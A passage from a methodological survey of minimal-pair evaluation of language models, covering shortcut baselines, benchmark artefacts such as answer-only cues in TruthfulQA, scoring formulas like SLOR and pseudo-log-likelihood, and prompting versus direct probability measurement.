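Güven and colleagues compared the two kinds of edit in the seven languages where their set contains both. In 939 pairs, the program replaced the word that permitted the polarity item, for example turning "hardly ever" into "easily ever". In 1,835 pairs, it deleted the word. The twelve multilingual models averaged 93.1% on the replacement pairs and 90.8% on the deletion pairs. The average log-probability margin was also wider for replacements, at 8.69 compared with 6.59 for deletions. Of the 14 neural models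 they tested, 12 did worse on deletions, by up to 6 points.

The difference is in the expected direction, since a shorter corrupted variant should be harder to rank below the correct one. But swapping words also introduces a cue, because "easily ever spoken" is an odd phrase regardless of the rule for "ever". The 5-gram models score 71.6% on swaps and 60.0% on deletions, which shows how strong that cue is. Güven and colleagues conclude that the difference in length does not distort their results. A difference of two or three points is small compared with the differences between models, but it is not clear which kind of pair gives the more accurate score. The set doesn't make both kinds from the same sentences, but a tester could do so and report the scores separately.

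### Simple baselines on template sentences

Templates make it easy to produce pairs that a simple rule can solve, because every sentence from one template has the same structure. Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, examined the extent of this problem in BLiMP and in Zorro, a similar set with simpler vocabulary. Zorro was built for models trained on speech to children, such as BabyBERTa, a small transformer whose training data contained about as many words as a six-year-old has heard.

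Vázquez Martínez and colleagues trained two 5-gram models on the same speech to children, one on words and one on parts of speech such as noun and verb. These models use only the previous four words or parts of speech as context. At least one of the two beat BabyBERTa on 11 of Zorro's 23 types of contrast and on about a third of BLiMP's 67. BabyBERTa was still better on average, scoring 78.9% on Zorro against 63.4% for the word model. The average alone would not have shown how often a simpler model did better.

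They also wrote a simple rule by hand for each type of contrast, without using any grammatical structure. Choosing the sentence whose third-last word was "the" solved one type in Zorro perfectly. For another, choosing the sentence containing "more" or "fewer" was enough. The rules averaged 94.0% on Zorro and 84.4% on BLiMP, higher than the 81.5% that Warstadt and colleagues had reported for GPT-2.

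This doesn't mean that GPT-2 uses such rules. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues could look at the test sentences before writing their rules, while a model trained only on ordinary text doesn't see them. But the rules show that we can't use these sentences to tell a model that has learned the grammar from one that uses a shortcut. Four of BLiMP's six types of subject-verb agreement place the subject right next to the verb. In the other two, another noun stands between them, but the subject is always the first noun in the sentence, so "agree with the first noun" works every time. A better template would sometimes put a different noun before the subject.

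More varied sentences did not remove the problem. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues recommend a set of 2,391 pairs that they built from linguists' published examples. A trigram model scored with SLOR did about as well on this set as several versions of BabyBERTa and came close to a larger model trained on 10 million words. The trigram model had an advantage, however, because it was trained on 100 million words.

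Popa and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training every model on the same Romanian text.

| Training text | Trigram model | GPT-2 | GPT-BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million words of video captions | 55% | 65% | 70% |
| 1 million words of children's books, speech to children and subtitles | 62% | 65% | 71% |
| 10 million words of video captions | 61% | 73% | 77% |

With a million words of training text from books, speech and subtitles, GPT-2 was only three points more accurate than the trigram model on the linguists' pairs, and their uncertainty intervals overlap. With ten million words of captions, it was twelve points more accurate. A baseline is most informative when it has the same training text as the model under test, because the gap then shows how much the larger model has learned from that text beyond short word sequences. For commercial models, whose training data is secret,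 the best substitute is an n-gram model trained on a large general corpus.

### Answers that need no question

When a pair comes with a context, such as a question or an earlier sentence, the variants alone should not reveal which one is correct. The best-known failure is TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions that many people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. Its multiple-choice version gives one true answer and several false ones for each question. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision procedure could in theory reach 79.6% accuracy without seeing the question.

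The procedure used two tricks that relied on the habits of the people who wrote the answers. The first was to rule out options that meant the same thing, because the writers had often included several wordings of the same false answer. For a question about the song "Puff the Magic Dragon", one option mentioned smoking weed and another smoking marijuana, so neither can be right if only one option is. The second trick was to choose the answer that differed most from the others. On the 256 questions that TurnTrout analyzed, this trick alone scored 73%, compared with 22.4% for guessing. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 66.6% when it applied both tricks, again without the question. TurnTrout later noted a logical slip in the labeling that may make the 79.6% slightly too high.

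*New Improved Multiple Choice TruthfulQA* notes that TruthfulQA was originally scored by computing the log-probability of each answer separately and taking the highest. Other researchers then showed models all the answers at once and asked for a choice. The original method prevents a model from looking for the odd one out, because the model never sees the answers together. The paper nevertheless introduces a version with two options per question.

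Scoring answers separately does not remove cues within a single answer, such as its length. Mark Kurzeja, who worked with TurnTrout on the analysis, found this fault in the question-answering part of HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognize made-up answers. The made-up answers were usually longer, and a rule that called every answer of more than 27 characters made up was right 93.3% of the time, while GPT-3.5 scored 62.6%. The cut-off was the one that worked best on the same data, which raises the rule's accuracy somewhat but is very unlikely to explain the 30-point gap.

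The two-option version of TruthfulQA also has such cues. *Judging by the Cover* describes a plain logistic regression that separates the benchmark's true answers from its false ones without using the question. It uses six features: whether the answer opens with a negation, how many negations it contains, how much it hedges, its number of words, the average length of its tokens and the variety of its vocabulary. The paper's procedure for cleaning a set counts a difference between two answers only if it runs in the same direction as the overall difference across the set. This is sensible, because longer true answers do no harm if the false answer is longer in just as many pairs.

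#### What the score should be without the context

A tester checks for artefacts by scoring the same variants without the context and comparing the result with chance. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four language models only the answer options from three multiple-choice datasets. In 11 of the 12 model-dataset combinations, the models beat the baseline of always choosing the most common answer, by up to 33 percentage points.

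Some of this success may be legitimate. Balepur and colleagues found no evidence that memorization alone explained it. They also found that models could to some extent infer a plausible question from the options, and sometimes the exact one. If three options would be wrong answers to any likely question and the fourth is a well-known fact, a model can use its knowledge to choose the fourth without seeing the question, though this is not the knowledge the test is meant to measure.

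The score a model should get on a sound test without the context therefore depends on what makes the correct variant correct. In ContraPro, a model that cannot see the noun the pronoun refers to should score near 33%, and a score well above that points to an artefact. In FACTOR, a model that already knows that someone became Chief Justice in 1985 can choose the correct variant without the opening of the document, so a score above chance does not by itself point to an artefact. The difference between the FACTOR scores with and without the opening measures how much the model gains from it.

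#### Disturbing the context

A model can also use the context in a way the tester did not intend. By 2020, translation systems that read several sentences at once scored well on ContraPro, which suggested that they could work out what a pronoun refers to. *ContraCAT* (Stojanovski, Krojer and colleagues, 2020) added small amounts of distracting text to the items without changing which pronoun was correct, and scores fell sharply.

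A system that identified the right noun and its gender should have handled the additions, but one that relied on a shortcut might not have. For example, a system that always matched the gender of the nearest noun would pass every item where that gender was correct, but it would fail if an added phrase put a noun of a different gender closer. Removing the context would not have exposed this shortcut, because the system needs the context to use it.

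Stojanovski and colleagues then wrote templates that separately test whether a system can identify the nouns a pronoun could refer to, pick the right one, and know its gender in German. They concluded that the systems relied on surface heuristics that failed when a translation required real reasoning. These systems were small by current standards, so the result is more about ContraPro than about models in use today. A high ContraPro score alone is not enough evidence that a system resolves pronouns. Anyone who uses the set can repeat the experiment on a newer model by adding a neutral sentence with a noun of another gender and checking whether the score holds.

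### Memorized source text

None of the checks above detects a model that has memorized the source text. Speakers will still accept the pairs, and an n-gram model trained on other text will score no better than usual. Publishing a test set increases the risk of memorization, because the file often puts the correct and corrupted variants side by side.

The safest remedy for memorisation is to use text published after the model's training data ended. This is practical when the corruptions are rule-based, because the same program can be run on new text. The model may also score lower on new text for other reasons, such as unfamiliar names, so the comparison needs an older model trained on neither set of texts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model under test scores 94% on old news and 88% on new news, while the older model scores 84% and 82%. The older model's two-point drop reflects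 the difficulty of the new text, so the other four points of the newer model's six-point drop are probably due to memorisation. This estimate is rough, particularly if either model scores close to 100%, where differences in difficulty have less effect on the score.

Researchers who train their own models can avoid the problem at the start. Padovani and colleagues made their pairs from parts of each corpus that they had kept out of training. Popa and colleagues split their training text by document, so that no video or book was divided between the training data and the text they used to decide when to stop training. They also removed near-duplicates, including short clips that reappeared inside longer compilations, because a copy left in the training data would expose the model to held-out text.

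If a model's training data is secret, the tester has to rely on the cut-off date its developer reports. Texts published after that date can still quote or reprint older material, as anniversary articles and news agency copy often do, so it helps to search the web for a sample of the sentences first. A new set also loses its advantage once it is public and later models train on it. If a program makes the pairs by rule, the tester can run it on new sentences for each generation of models. Templates can take new words but keep the same structures, and hand-written pairs like the Romanian ones take as much work to replace as they did to write.

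## Turning probabilities into a score

Comparing two variants of a text requires a formula that turns the token probabilities of each into one number. The usual formulas nearly always rank the two variants the same way if they have the same number of tokens and equally common words. The rankings can differ when an edit removes a word, or when the wrong form of a verb splits into more tokens than the right one.

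### Sum, mean and SLOR

For a text $s$ of $n$ tokens, let $p(s)$ be the log-probability from the opening section. Let $u(s)$ be the total that the same tokens would get from their frequencies alone, ignoring the words around them. The three usual scores are

$$\text{sum}(s) = p(s) \qquad \text{mean}(s) = \frac{p(s)}{n} \qquad \text{SLOR}(s) = \frac{p(s) - u(s)}{n}$$

Summing the tokens' log-probabilities corrects for neither sentence length nor word frequency. The mean corrects for length, and the syntactic log-odds ratio (SLOR) corrects for both. SLOR measures how much more probable the tokens are in the sentence than they are in general, so a name that is rare in general barely lowers the sentence's score.

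The choice can decide the outcome. In this invented example, the corrupted variant is missing one word:

| Variant | Tokens | Sum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8 | −40.0 | −5.0 |
| Corrupted | 7 | −37.1 | −5.3 |

The model fails when scored by the sum but passes when scored by the mean. Deleting the word raised the total log-probability by 2.9. A deletion raises the mean only if it raises the total by more than the average negative log-probability of the remaining tokens, which is 5.3 here. The result therefore depends on how predictable the rest of the text is. Suppose ten predictable tokens, each with a log-probability of −1.0, precede both variants and are included in the average. The means become −50.0/18 = −2.78 for the correct variant and −47.1/17 = −2.77 for the corrupted one, so the model now fails, although the edit is the same. A tester who uses the mean should average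 over the test sentence only.

SLOR also depends on how common the deleted word is. If the word's frequency alone gives it a log-probability of −5.0 and the other seven tokens total −56.0, the correct variant scores (−40.0 + 61.0)/8 = 2.63 and the corrupted one scores (−37.1 + 56.0)/7 = 2.70, so the model fails. If the deleted word were rarer, at −7.0, the correct variant would score 2.88 and the model would pass.

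Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), who built the Chinese set ZhoBLiMP, proposed a length correction that lies between the sum and the mean. It divides the total by the length raised to a power below one:

$$\frac{p(s)}{n^{\alpha}}, \qquad 0 < \alpha < 1$$

The score is the sum when $\alpha = 0$ and the mean when $\alpha = 1$. In the example above, the correct variant scores higher whenever $\alpha$ is greater than about 0.56, so the tester has to choose $\alpha$ before seeing the results.

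### Which formula to use

Much of the evidence comes from experiments on single sentences. In *Grammaticality, Acceptability, and Probability*, Lau, Clark and Lappin (2017) used n-gram models and simple recurrent networks to compare how well several formulas predicted people's ratings, and SLOR did best. *Do We Need Neural Models to Explain Human Judgments of Acceptability?* (2019) raised the possibility that the benefit of dividing by length depends on the language.

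Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2025), in *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*, asked whether one correction suits every model. They replaced SLOR with a formula that has two adjustable numbers:

$$\frac{p - \beta u + \gamma}{n}$$

SLOR is the special case in which $\beta$ is 1 and $\gamma$ is 0. Tjuatja and colleagues fitted $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to people's ratings of 1,450 English sentences, separately for each model in two transformer families, Pythia and OPT. In the Pythia models $\beta$ was always below 1, so SLOR overcorrects for frequency. The best $\gamma$ was always positive, which favors short sentences and so undoes part of the division by length. For the two largest Pythia models, the new formula raised the correlation with human ratings by up to 0.17 over SLOR and 0.33 over the plain sum. The upper limit was 0.86, the correlation between two halves of the raters.

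Larger models needed less correction for frequency. Tjuatja and colleagues traced this to larger models' greater ability to predict rare words from context. For example, a chemical's name is rare in general but not in a chemistry article.

These experiments don't settle the question for pairs. A formula for single sentences has to correct for differences in length and vocabulary, which a good pair never has. White and Arase replaced content words in BLiMP with rarer ones while keeping the contrast in each pair, and concluded from four open-weight models that large models are robust to rare words. The effect of a rare word mostly cancels out when the word occurs in both variants, so a frequency correction would change little.

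Popa and colleagues scored the same Romanian pairs by four formulas. The table gives accuracy on the 508 items that linguists wrote:

| Model | Sum | Mean per token | Mean per word | SLOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 trained on 1 million words of captions | 53.0% | 64.9% | 55.1% | 64.6% |
| GPT-2 trained on 10 million words of captions | 63.2% | 73.4% | 61.8% | 72.5% |
| RoGPT2, a pretrained Romanian model | 93.9% | 87.2% | 87.2% | 90.4% |
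| RoBERT, a pretrained Romanian masked model | 92.5% | 90.7% | 91.9% | 92.3% |

Switching from the sum to SLOR raises the small models by 9 to 12 points and lowers RoGPT2 by 3.5. It also reverses the order of the two pretrained models, though neither model's lead is large for 508 items.

The account by Hu and colleagues is a reason to prefer the sum for grammatical errors, because the factor $K/\varepsilon$ applies to whole sentences, whatever their lengths. A model that has learned the distribution of human text well should therefore pass on the uncorrected sum, and RoGPT2 does best on it. Small models' low scores on the sum may mostly reflect the probability lost to extra tokens. Popa and colleagues use SLOR as their main score, and report that the Dutch set BLiMP-NL recommends it for comparing models. The sum is a sensible default for a well-trained model, reported with a second formula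 whenever the variants differ in length. If the two formulas lead to different conclusions, the result is weak.

### Words that split into several tokens

By the chain rule, the log-probabilities of a word's pieces add up to the log-probability of the whole word. Splitting a word therefore does no harm to the sum, with one exception. Suppose that a tokenizer splits "sleeps" into "sleep" and "s", and that the test sentences have no full stop. Then

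$$P(\text{The cats sleeps}) = P(\text{The cats sleep}) \cdot P(\text{s} \mid \text{The cats sleep})$$

The second factor cannot exceed 1, so "The cats sleep" is never less probable than the other variant. A model passes this pair even if it has learned nothing about agreement, and it fails "The cat sleeps" against "The cat sleep" for the same reason. Without a full stop, the score for "sleep" includes the probability of every text that continues with "s" or "ing". Adding a full stop to both variants and including it in the score fixes this.

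The mean per token is more vulnerable. After the first token of a rare word, the remaining tokens are usually easy to predict, and they raise the mean. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the correct variant has six tokens and totals −30.0, a mean of −5.0. The corrupted variant has the same number of words, but its wrong verb form takes three tokens instead of one, and its eight tokens total −34.0, a mean of −4.25. The model passes if variants are scored by the sum, but fails if they are scored by the mean because the corrupted variant's mean is higher.

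Splitting words into tokens can also raise a model's score. In the Romanian results, dividing by the number of tokens raised the small GPT-2 models' scores by 10 to 12 points, while dividing by the number of words changed them by about two points at most. The gain seems to come from how the words split, possibly because the correct forms in this set tend to have more tokens. In that case, the gain would be an artefact of the token counts. A tester can check this by always choosing the variant with more tokens and seeing whether that beats chance.

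### Models that fill in masked words

Masked models such as BERT learn to predict a hidden token from the words on both sides of it. They have no left-to-right chain of predictions to multiply, so testers hide each token in turn and add up the results:

$$\text{PLL}(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(t_i \mid \text{all the other tokens of } s)$$

The pseudo-log-likelihood differs from the log-probability of the sentence because it counts the same relation between words more than once. In "The cats sleep", the plural noun and the plural verb each make the other easier to predict.

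Words split into several tokens distort this score badly. If "Cordelia" is split into "Cord" and "elia", a model can guess either piece from the other, so a rare name scores like a common word. In *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, Kauf and Ivanova (2023) hide the later pieces of a word along with the piece to be predicted. The model then has to predict "Cord" from the rest of the sentence alone, but can still use "Cord" to predict "elia". Popa and colleagues score RoBERT this way, and *Understanding Syntactic Generalization in Structure-inducing Language Models* (2025) does the same for the masked models it tests.

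*How Furiously Can Colourless Green Ideas Sleep?* (2020) found that models that read in both directions predicted people's ratings of sentences much better than left-to-right models did. Some of such an advantage can come from the scoring formula. Popa and colleagues trained GPT-BERT, a type of model that can read a sentence either left to right or in both directions, on ten million words of captions. With the sum, it scored 67.3% reading left to right and 79.1% reading in both directions. With SLOR, it scored 77.5% and 79.4%, which reduced the gap from 12 points to two.

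### Scoring only the words after the edit

The tokens before the edit cancel out in a left-to-right model, but the tester still has to decide whether to count the edited word itself. For example, "The keys to the cabinets are rusty" can be corrupted to "The key to the cabinets are rusty", where the edit is in the subject but the error only shows at "are". Suppose, with invented numbers, that "keys" has a log-probability of −9.0 and "key" has −7.5, while "are" has −1.0 after the plural subject and −2.2 after the singular one. If the other words score the same, counting the edited word makes the corrupted variant score 0.3 higher, because "key" is more common than "keys". If only "are" is scored, the correct variant scores 1.2 higher.

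Scoring only the words after the edit is best when the edited word is correct in itself but sets up a later error, or when the edit deletes a word. This method leaves nothing to score if the error is the last word of the text. It also compares predictions from two different openings, and one opening may make the next word more likely for reasons unrelated to grammar.

SyntaxGym is a set of 34 hand-written English tests with about 20 items each. It scores only a critical region of each sentence. Each item has two to four versions of the same sentence, and a model passes the item only if its scores for the region satisfy several inequalities at once. A model that guessed at random on two independent comparisons would pass 25% of the time.

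### One answer in several wordings

When the options are short answers to a question, a model may spread its probability for the right answer over several ways of writing it. Holtzman and colleagues named this surface-form competition in 2021. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (Katz, 2026) gives the example of "Paris" competing with "PARIS".

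Suppose a tester asks a model for the largest city in the United States, and the model gives a probability of 30% to the complete answer "New York", 20% to "New York City", 10% to "NYC" and 25% to "Los Angeles". The model gives the right city 60% in total, but it fails a test that compares only "New York City" with "Los Angeles".

The tester can add up the probabilities of all the acceptable wordings, if the list is short enough to write out. Another remedy is to subtract what the answer would score without the question:

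$$\log P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) - \log P(\text{answer} \mid \text{neutral text})$$

The neutral text might be "The answer is". This method resembles SLOR, but it corrects for the whole answer rather than for each token. Katz takes simpler precautions, such as formatting every option the same way, adding a leading space where the tokenizer requires one, and repeating the test with other response formats. Listing the options in the question also removes most of the competition, but it changes the test, because the model is then answering a question about the options.

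Competition from paraphrases affects the comparison much less when the two sentences are nearly identical. "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps" both lose probability to the same paraphrases, such as "The cats are asleep".

### Text before the pair

Most test sets score each sentence by itself, although models train on long documents. In *Language model acceptability judgements are not always robust to context*, Sinha, Gauthier and colleagues (2022) put up to about 1,000 tokens of other text before pairs from BLiMP and SyntaxGym, using the same text for both variants. They tested GPT-2 and five OPT models of up to 6.7 billion parameters.

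| Text before the pair | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unrelated Wikipedia sentences | No significant change |
| Grammatical sentences testing the same rule | Up to 20 points higher |
| Ungrammatical sentences testing other rules | Up to 20 points lower |
| Ungrammatical sentences breaking the same rule | More than 70 points lower in the largest model |

The last effect grew with the length of the text and the size of the model. It pushed accuracy far below chance, meaning the models consistently preferred the error. Sinha and colleagues checked whether shared words or similar sentence structures could explain the changes and found only weak correlations. They attribute the changes to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its input without further training. After dozens of sentences with the same mistake, the most likely continuation is another sentence with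 that mistake.

The program should therefore score each pair separately, without combining items in one input. Original context from found text should be safe if it is ordinary prose. Learners' essays and dialect subtitles are riskier because they may repeat the form that the test counts as an error. The Wikipedia result may not hold for much larger models, since sensitivity to ungrammatical text grew with model size.

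Later studies of context examined ratings of single sentences. People rate odd sentences higher in context and good ones slightly lower, an effect known as compression. *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts* (2026) reports this compression in two language models that rated how much sense a sentence makes. A Llama model's ratings followed the human trend almost exactly, while a Phi model gave the top rating to sentences in context 18 times as often as Llama did. *Assessing the Effect of Context in Multi-domain Acceptability Judgment* (2026) also found that context can shift models' ratings, by amounts that depend on the model and the subject area. These results suggest that context will often narrow the gap between two variants, but they don't show how often it reverses the order.

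### Margins

The margin of a pair is the score of the correct variant minus that of the corrupted one. It gives more information than a pass or a fail. *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* (Hu, Mahowald and others, 2024) compared margins with people's yes-or-no judgements of the same sentences. The less surprising a sentence was relative to its partner, the more often people accepted it. The correlations between relative surprise and acceptance were −0.74 and −0.67 for two versions of GPT-3.

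Margins also show which passes are fragile. A pass with a margin of 0.1 may become a failure if the formula or the preceding text changes, while one with a margin of 8 probably won't. Reporting the median margin and the share of pairs with margins close to zero is useful because a few very large margins can dominate an average. Katz suggests that a larger gap may indicate greater confidence, but treats this as an open question.

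Margins from different models are not on the same scale. Suppose that two variants differ only in their last token. A model computes a raw score $z$ for each possible token and converts these scores into probabilities, and the margin is then

$$\log P(c) - \log P(w) = \frac{z_c - z_w}{T}$$

$T$ is the temperature, a setting that makes the probabilities sharper or flatter and is normally 1. Halving $T$ doubles every such margin but doesn't change any pass or fail result. Models differ in sharpness even at the same temperature, for example because of instruction tuning, so a model with margins twice as wide may be better at grammar or may just have sharper probabilities.

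Margins also depend on the scoring formula. A margin per token depends on how a model's tokenizer splits words, and a pseudo-log-likelihood counts relations that a left-to-right sum does not. Within one model, testers can still compare margins across phenomena if the formula is the same and the pairs are similar in length. Accuracy is safer for comparing models, as is the correlation of each model's margins with human ratings, because doubling all the margins changes neither.

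### What a report must state

Two testers with the same pairs and the same model can get different accuracies from choices that papers often leave out. The appendix by Popa and colleagues is a good model of what to record:

- **The model.** Popa and colleagues give the exact revision of each downloaded model, since developers sometimes replace the files under the same name. The numerical precision matters too, because rounding can flip pairs with tiny margins.
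- **The start of the text.** Popa and colleagues put a marker for the beginning of the text before each sentence and score every token. Tjuatja and colleagues could do that for the OPT models, but the Pythia models had trained without such a marker, so they left out the first token's probability. In a German pair that begins with "Die" or "Der", that would leave out the edited word itself.
- **Spaces, punctuation and characters.** The Romanian letters "ș" and "ş" look almost the same but are different characters, and may become different tokens. Popa and colleagues converted their test sentences to the form used in the training text. The report should also state whether the score includes a full stop or a marker for the end of the text.
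- **The formula.** This includes whether length means tokens or words, and which tokens count when the tester scores only part of the sentence. For a masked model, it includes which pieces of a word the program hides together.
- **The word frequencies behind SLOR.** Popa and colleagues took them from Wikipedia and a sample of web text for the pretrained models. Tjuatja and colleagues had no access to the full training text of the OPT models, so they estimated the frequencies from text that the largest one generated.
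- **The context.** The report should give any text placed before the variants, word for word, and say whether the score includes it.

The most useful data to publish is the log-probability of every token in every variant. Readers can then compute the sum, the mean or the margins without rerunning the model, and find the pairs that pass under one formula but fail under another.

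## Asking a model to choose

A tester can ask the model which variant is correct instead of comparing the variants' probabilities. The formulas in the previous section need the model's probability for every token of a text the tester supplies. Anyone can compute these for a model with public weights, but companies that sell access to a model online rarely provide them. Text probabilities can also mislead when a model reasons before it answers, or when its developer has tuned it to follow instructions.

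### What the main providers offer

Hu and Levy (2023) report in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* that OpenAI stopped letting testers see the log-probability that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct gives to any token they choose. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) describes a more limited service, which returns the log-probability of each token the model writes and of up to five of the most likely alternatives at each position. A tester can't use this to score "The cats sleeps", because the model would have to write that sentence itself. It is enough for a yes/no question, because "Yes" and "No" will usually both be among the most likely tokens.

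Newer OpenAI models give less access to log-probabilities. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, log-probabilities are available only with reasoning turned off, which is possible in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gave 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for the base models babbage-002 and davinci-002. OpenAI also plans to shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which answer without reasoning first, on 14 January 2027.

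Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash returned log-probabilities, but J_Kvt reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, on Google's developer forum, that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash did not. The reply was that this is intended for all 3.x models. Anthropic's 2025 documentation, from the time of Claude Opus 4, lists log-probabilities among the settings that its OpenAI-compatible interface ignores.

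### Models that reason first

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, which the provider may hide, before it gives an answer. The probability of "Yes" then depends on what the model happened to write on that occasion. For a question $q$, the overall probability is a sum over every possible reasoning text $r$:

$$P(\text{Yes} \mid q) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid q)\, P(\text{Yes} \mid q, r)$$

Testers can't list every response that would express a given choice, so they estimate its probability by asking the same question many times and counting the answers. If the true probability is 0.7, the standard error after 20 repeats is about 0.10, which is too large to separate 0.70 from 0.75. Reducing it to 0.02 takes about 525 repeats. For thousands of pairs, it is more practical to ask once or twice per pair and report accuracy without margins.

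Reasoning also changes what the test measures. A model that reasons can recall the rule for subject-verb agreement, find the subject and check the verb. Its answer then gives little information about which verb form it would write without reasoning first.

### Three ways of asking

| Method | What the model receives | What the tester compares |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no question | One variant and the question "Is the following sentence grammatically acceptable?" | The probability of "Yes" for each variant |
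| Side by side | Both variants, labeled A and B, and the question which is acceptable | The probabilities of "A" and "B" |
| Frame | "The following sentence is grammatically acceptable." and then one variant | The log-probability of the text for each variant |

Ide, Nishida and colleagues (2024), in *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments*, compared these methods with plain sentence probability on BLiMP and CLiMP, a similar Chinese dataset. They averaged the results over five wordings of each method.

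#### The yes/no question

The score of a sentence $s$ is the probability of "Yes" as a share of the two permitted answers:

$$\text{score}(s) = \frac{P(\text{Yes} \mid s)}{P(\text{Yes} \mid s) + P(\text{No} \mid s)}$$

A tester can require the model to answer "Yes" for the correct variant and "No" for the corrupted one, or only to give "Yes" a higher score for the correct variant. A model that scores "Yes" at 0.95 for the correct variant and 0.80 for the corrupted one passes the second test but fails the first, because it also answers "Yes" for the corrupted variant. Comparing the scores removes the effect of a general preference for "Yes", which many models may have.

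The comparison can depend on very small differences in score. In the experiments by White and Arase, the base model Llama-3.1-8B ranked 80.7% of pairs with common words correctly, though the correct variant scored only 0.05 higher on average. Someone who saw only the model's replies, not its probabilities, would probably see the same reply to both variants in many of those pairs.

A yes/no question also requires abilities beyond grammar. Hu and colleagues argue that a model that had never seen the word "grammatical" in training could have learned the structure of the language as well as any other model and still be unable to answer. The wording of the question also affects accuracy, especially for base models. The Llama-3 base model's accuracy on BLiMP had a standard deviation of 3.2 points across the five wordings of the yes/no question, compared with 0.5 across the five frames.

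An advantage of the yes/no question is that extra tokens in a variant barely affect the result. On BLiMP, Ide and colleagues found a correlation of only −0.019 between passing a pair and the number of extra tokens in its correct variant. For the frame, the correlation was −0.118, so models failed more often when the correct variant was longer.

#### Side by side

Showing a model both variants at once makes it clear what the question is about, but the model may prefer one label or position. Ide and colleagues assigned the correct variant to A or B at random, so a model without such a preference should have chosen A about half the time. On BLiMP, the Mixtral base model chose A in 70.1% of pairs. On the Chinese set, the Llama-3 base model chose A in 70.5%, while the Qwen2 base model chose it in only 35.9%. Because the preference doesn't always favor the first option, a tester has to measure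 it to correct for it.

A bias toward one option limits accuracy. If the correct answer is A in half the pairs and a model chooses A in 70.5%, at least 20.5% of its answers must be A where B is correct. Its accuracy therefore can't exceed 79.5%, however well it has learned the grammar. Llama-3 scored 68.0% on the Chinese set when asked to choose and 83.2% when evaluated by sentence probability.

The remedy is to ask twice, with the order reversed, and average the results. Let $d$ be the model's preference for the correct variant and $b$ its preference for the first option, both as differences in log-probability between the two labels. If the two simply add up, the correct variant gets $d + b$ when it comes first and $d - b$ when it comes second:

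$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(d + b) + (d - b)\big] = d$$

With $d = 0.5$ and $b = 2$, the model chooses correctly in one order (2.5) and wrongly in the other (−1.5), but it passes because the average, 0.5, is positive. Assigning the order at random, as Ide and colleagues did, spreads the errors evenly between A and B but doesn't remove them. If a provider returns only text, the tester can require the model to choose the correct variant in both orders. A model that always chooses the first option then scores zero, and one that guesses at random scores 25%.

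#### The frame

The frame needs no answer from the model, so it also works for base models that handle questions badly. The framing sentence $f$ is the same for both variants, and its probability cancels:

$$\log P(f, c) - \log P(f, w) = \log P(c \mid f) - \log P(w \mid f)$$

The tester therefore still compares the probabilities of the two variants, but puts a statement that the next sentence is acceptable before each one. According to Hu and colleagues, this statement should lower the error rate $\varepsilon$ and so widen the gap between the variants.

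In Ide and colleagues' main comparison of six models in each language, the frame beat plain sentence probability every time, by 0.4 to 6.4 points. The frame keeps the weaknesses of sentence probability, including its sensitivity to length. It also requires the same access to the probability of every token, so it can't be used with most commercial models.

### Asking against measuring

Hu and Levy were among the first to test whether prompting a model gives the same result as measuring its probabilities directly. They used six models, the largest of which were versions of GPT-3.5, and four tasks: predicting the last word of a sentence, choosing the more plausible of two last words, judging single sentences, and choosing between two sentences. For each task, they compared the measured probabilities with the answers to three kinds of prompt. For example, to test subject-verb agreement, one can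 compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", or quote that phrase in a prompt and ask which word is most likely to come next. A model that could report its own predictions perfectly would give the same probabilities both times.

Measuring probabilities nearly always gave better accuracy than asking the model, and the two methods agreed less as the task became less like predicting the next word. Hu and Levy concluded that a poor result from asking is not conclusive evidence that a model has failed to learn a rule. At the time, some linguists were using answers from GPT-3 and ChatGPT to draw strong conclusions about what models lacked.

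Hu and Levy also found that models did better when they saw the sentences side by side than one at a time, whereas Ide and colleagues found that nearly every model did better with the yes/no question. Differences in marking may explain much of this disagreement. Hu and Levy marked the yes/no answers strictly and averaged the side-by-side answers over both orders, which favored the side-by-side method. Ide and colleagues compared the scores for "Yes" and used one random order for the side-by-side sentences, which favored the yes/no question. Their study also used newer models.

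Asking a model to choose works better with larger models. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. Models below 70 billion parameters scored higher when judged by sentence probability than when asked to choose, and larger ones scored higher when asked.

The two methods often disagreed about individual pairs, even when both were accurate overall. Song and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

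$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of pairs on which the methods agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. They found a kappa of about 0.25. Suppose, with invented numbers, each method ranks 85% of pairs correctly. If their errors were unrelated, they would agree on 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of pairs. With a kappa of 0.25, they agree on about 81%, so when a model fails a pair by one method, it often passes that pair by the other.

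Song and colleagues then tested whether a model's answers reflect its own probabilities. They compared each model's answers with its own sentence probabilities and with those of other models, including copies of the same model trained from a different random starting point. If a model had special access to its own probabilities, its answers should have matched them better than they matched the probabilities of a near-identical copy. They found no such advantage. A model's answers about grammar therefore seem to come from knowledge that similar models share, perhaps including what they learned from text about grammar, and can't be used to measure its probabilities.

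### The 2026 comparison

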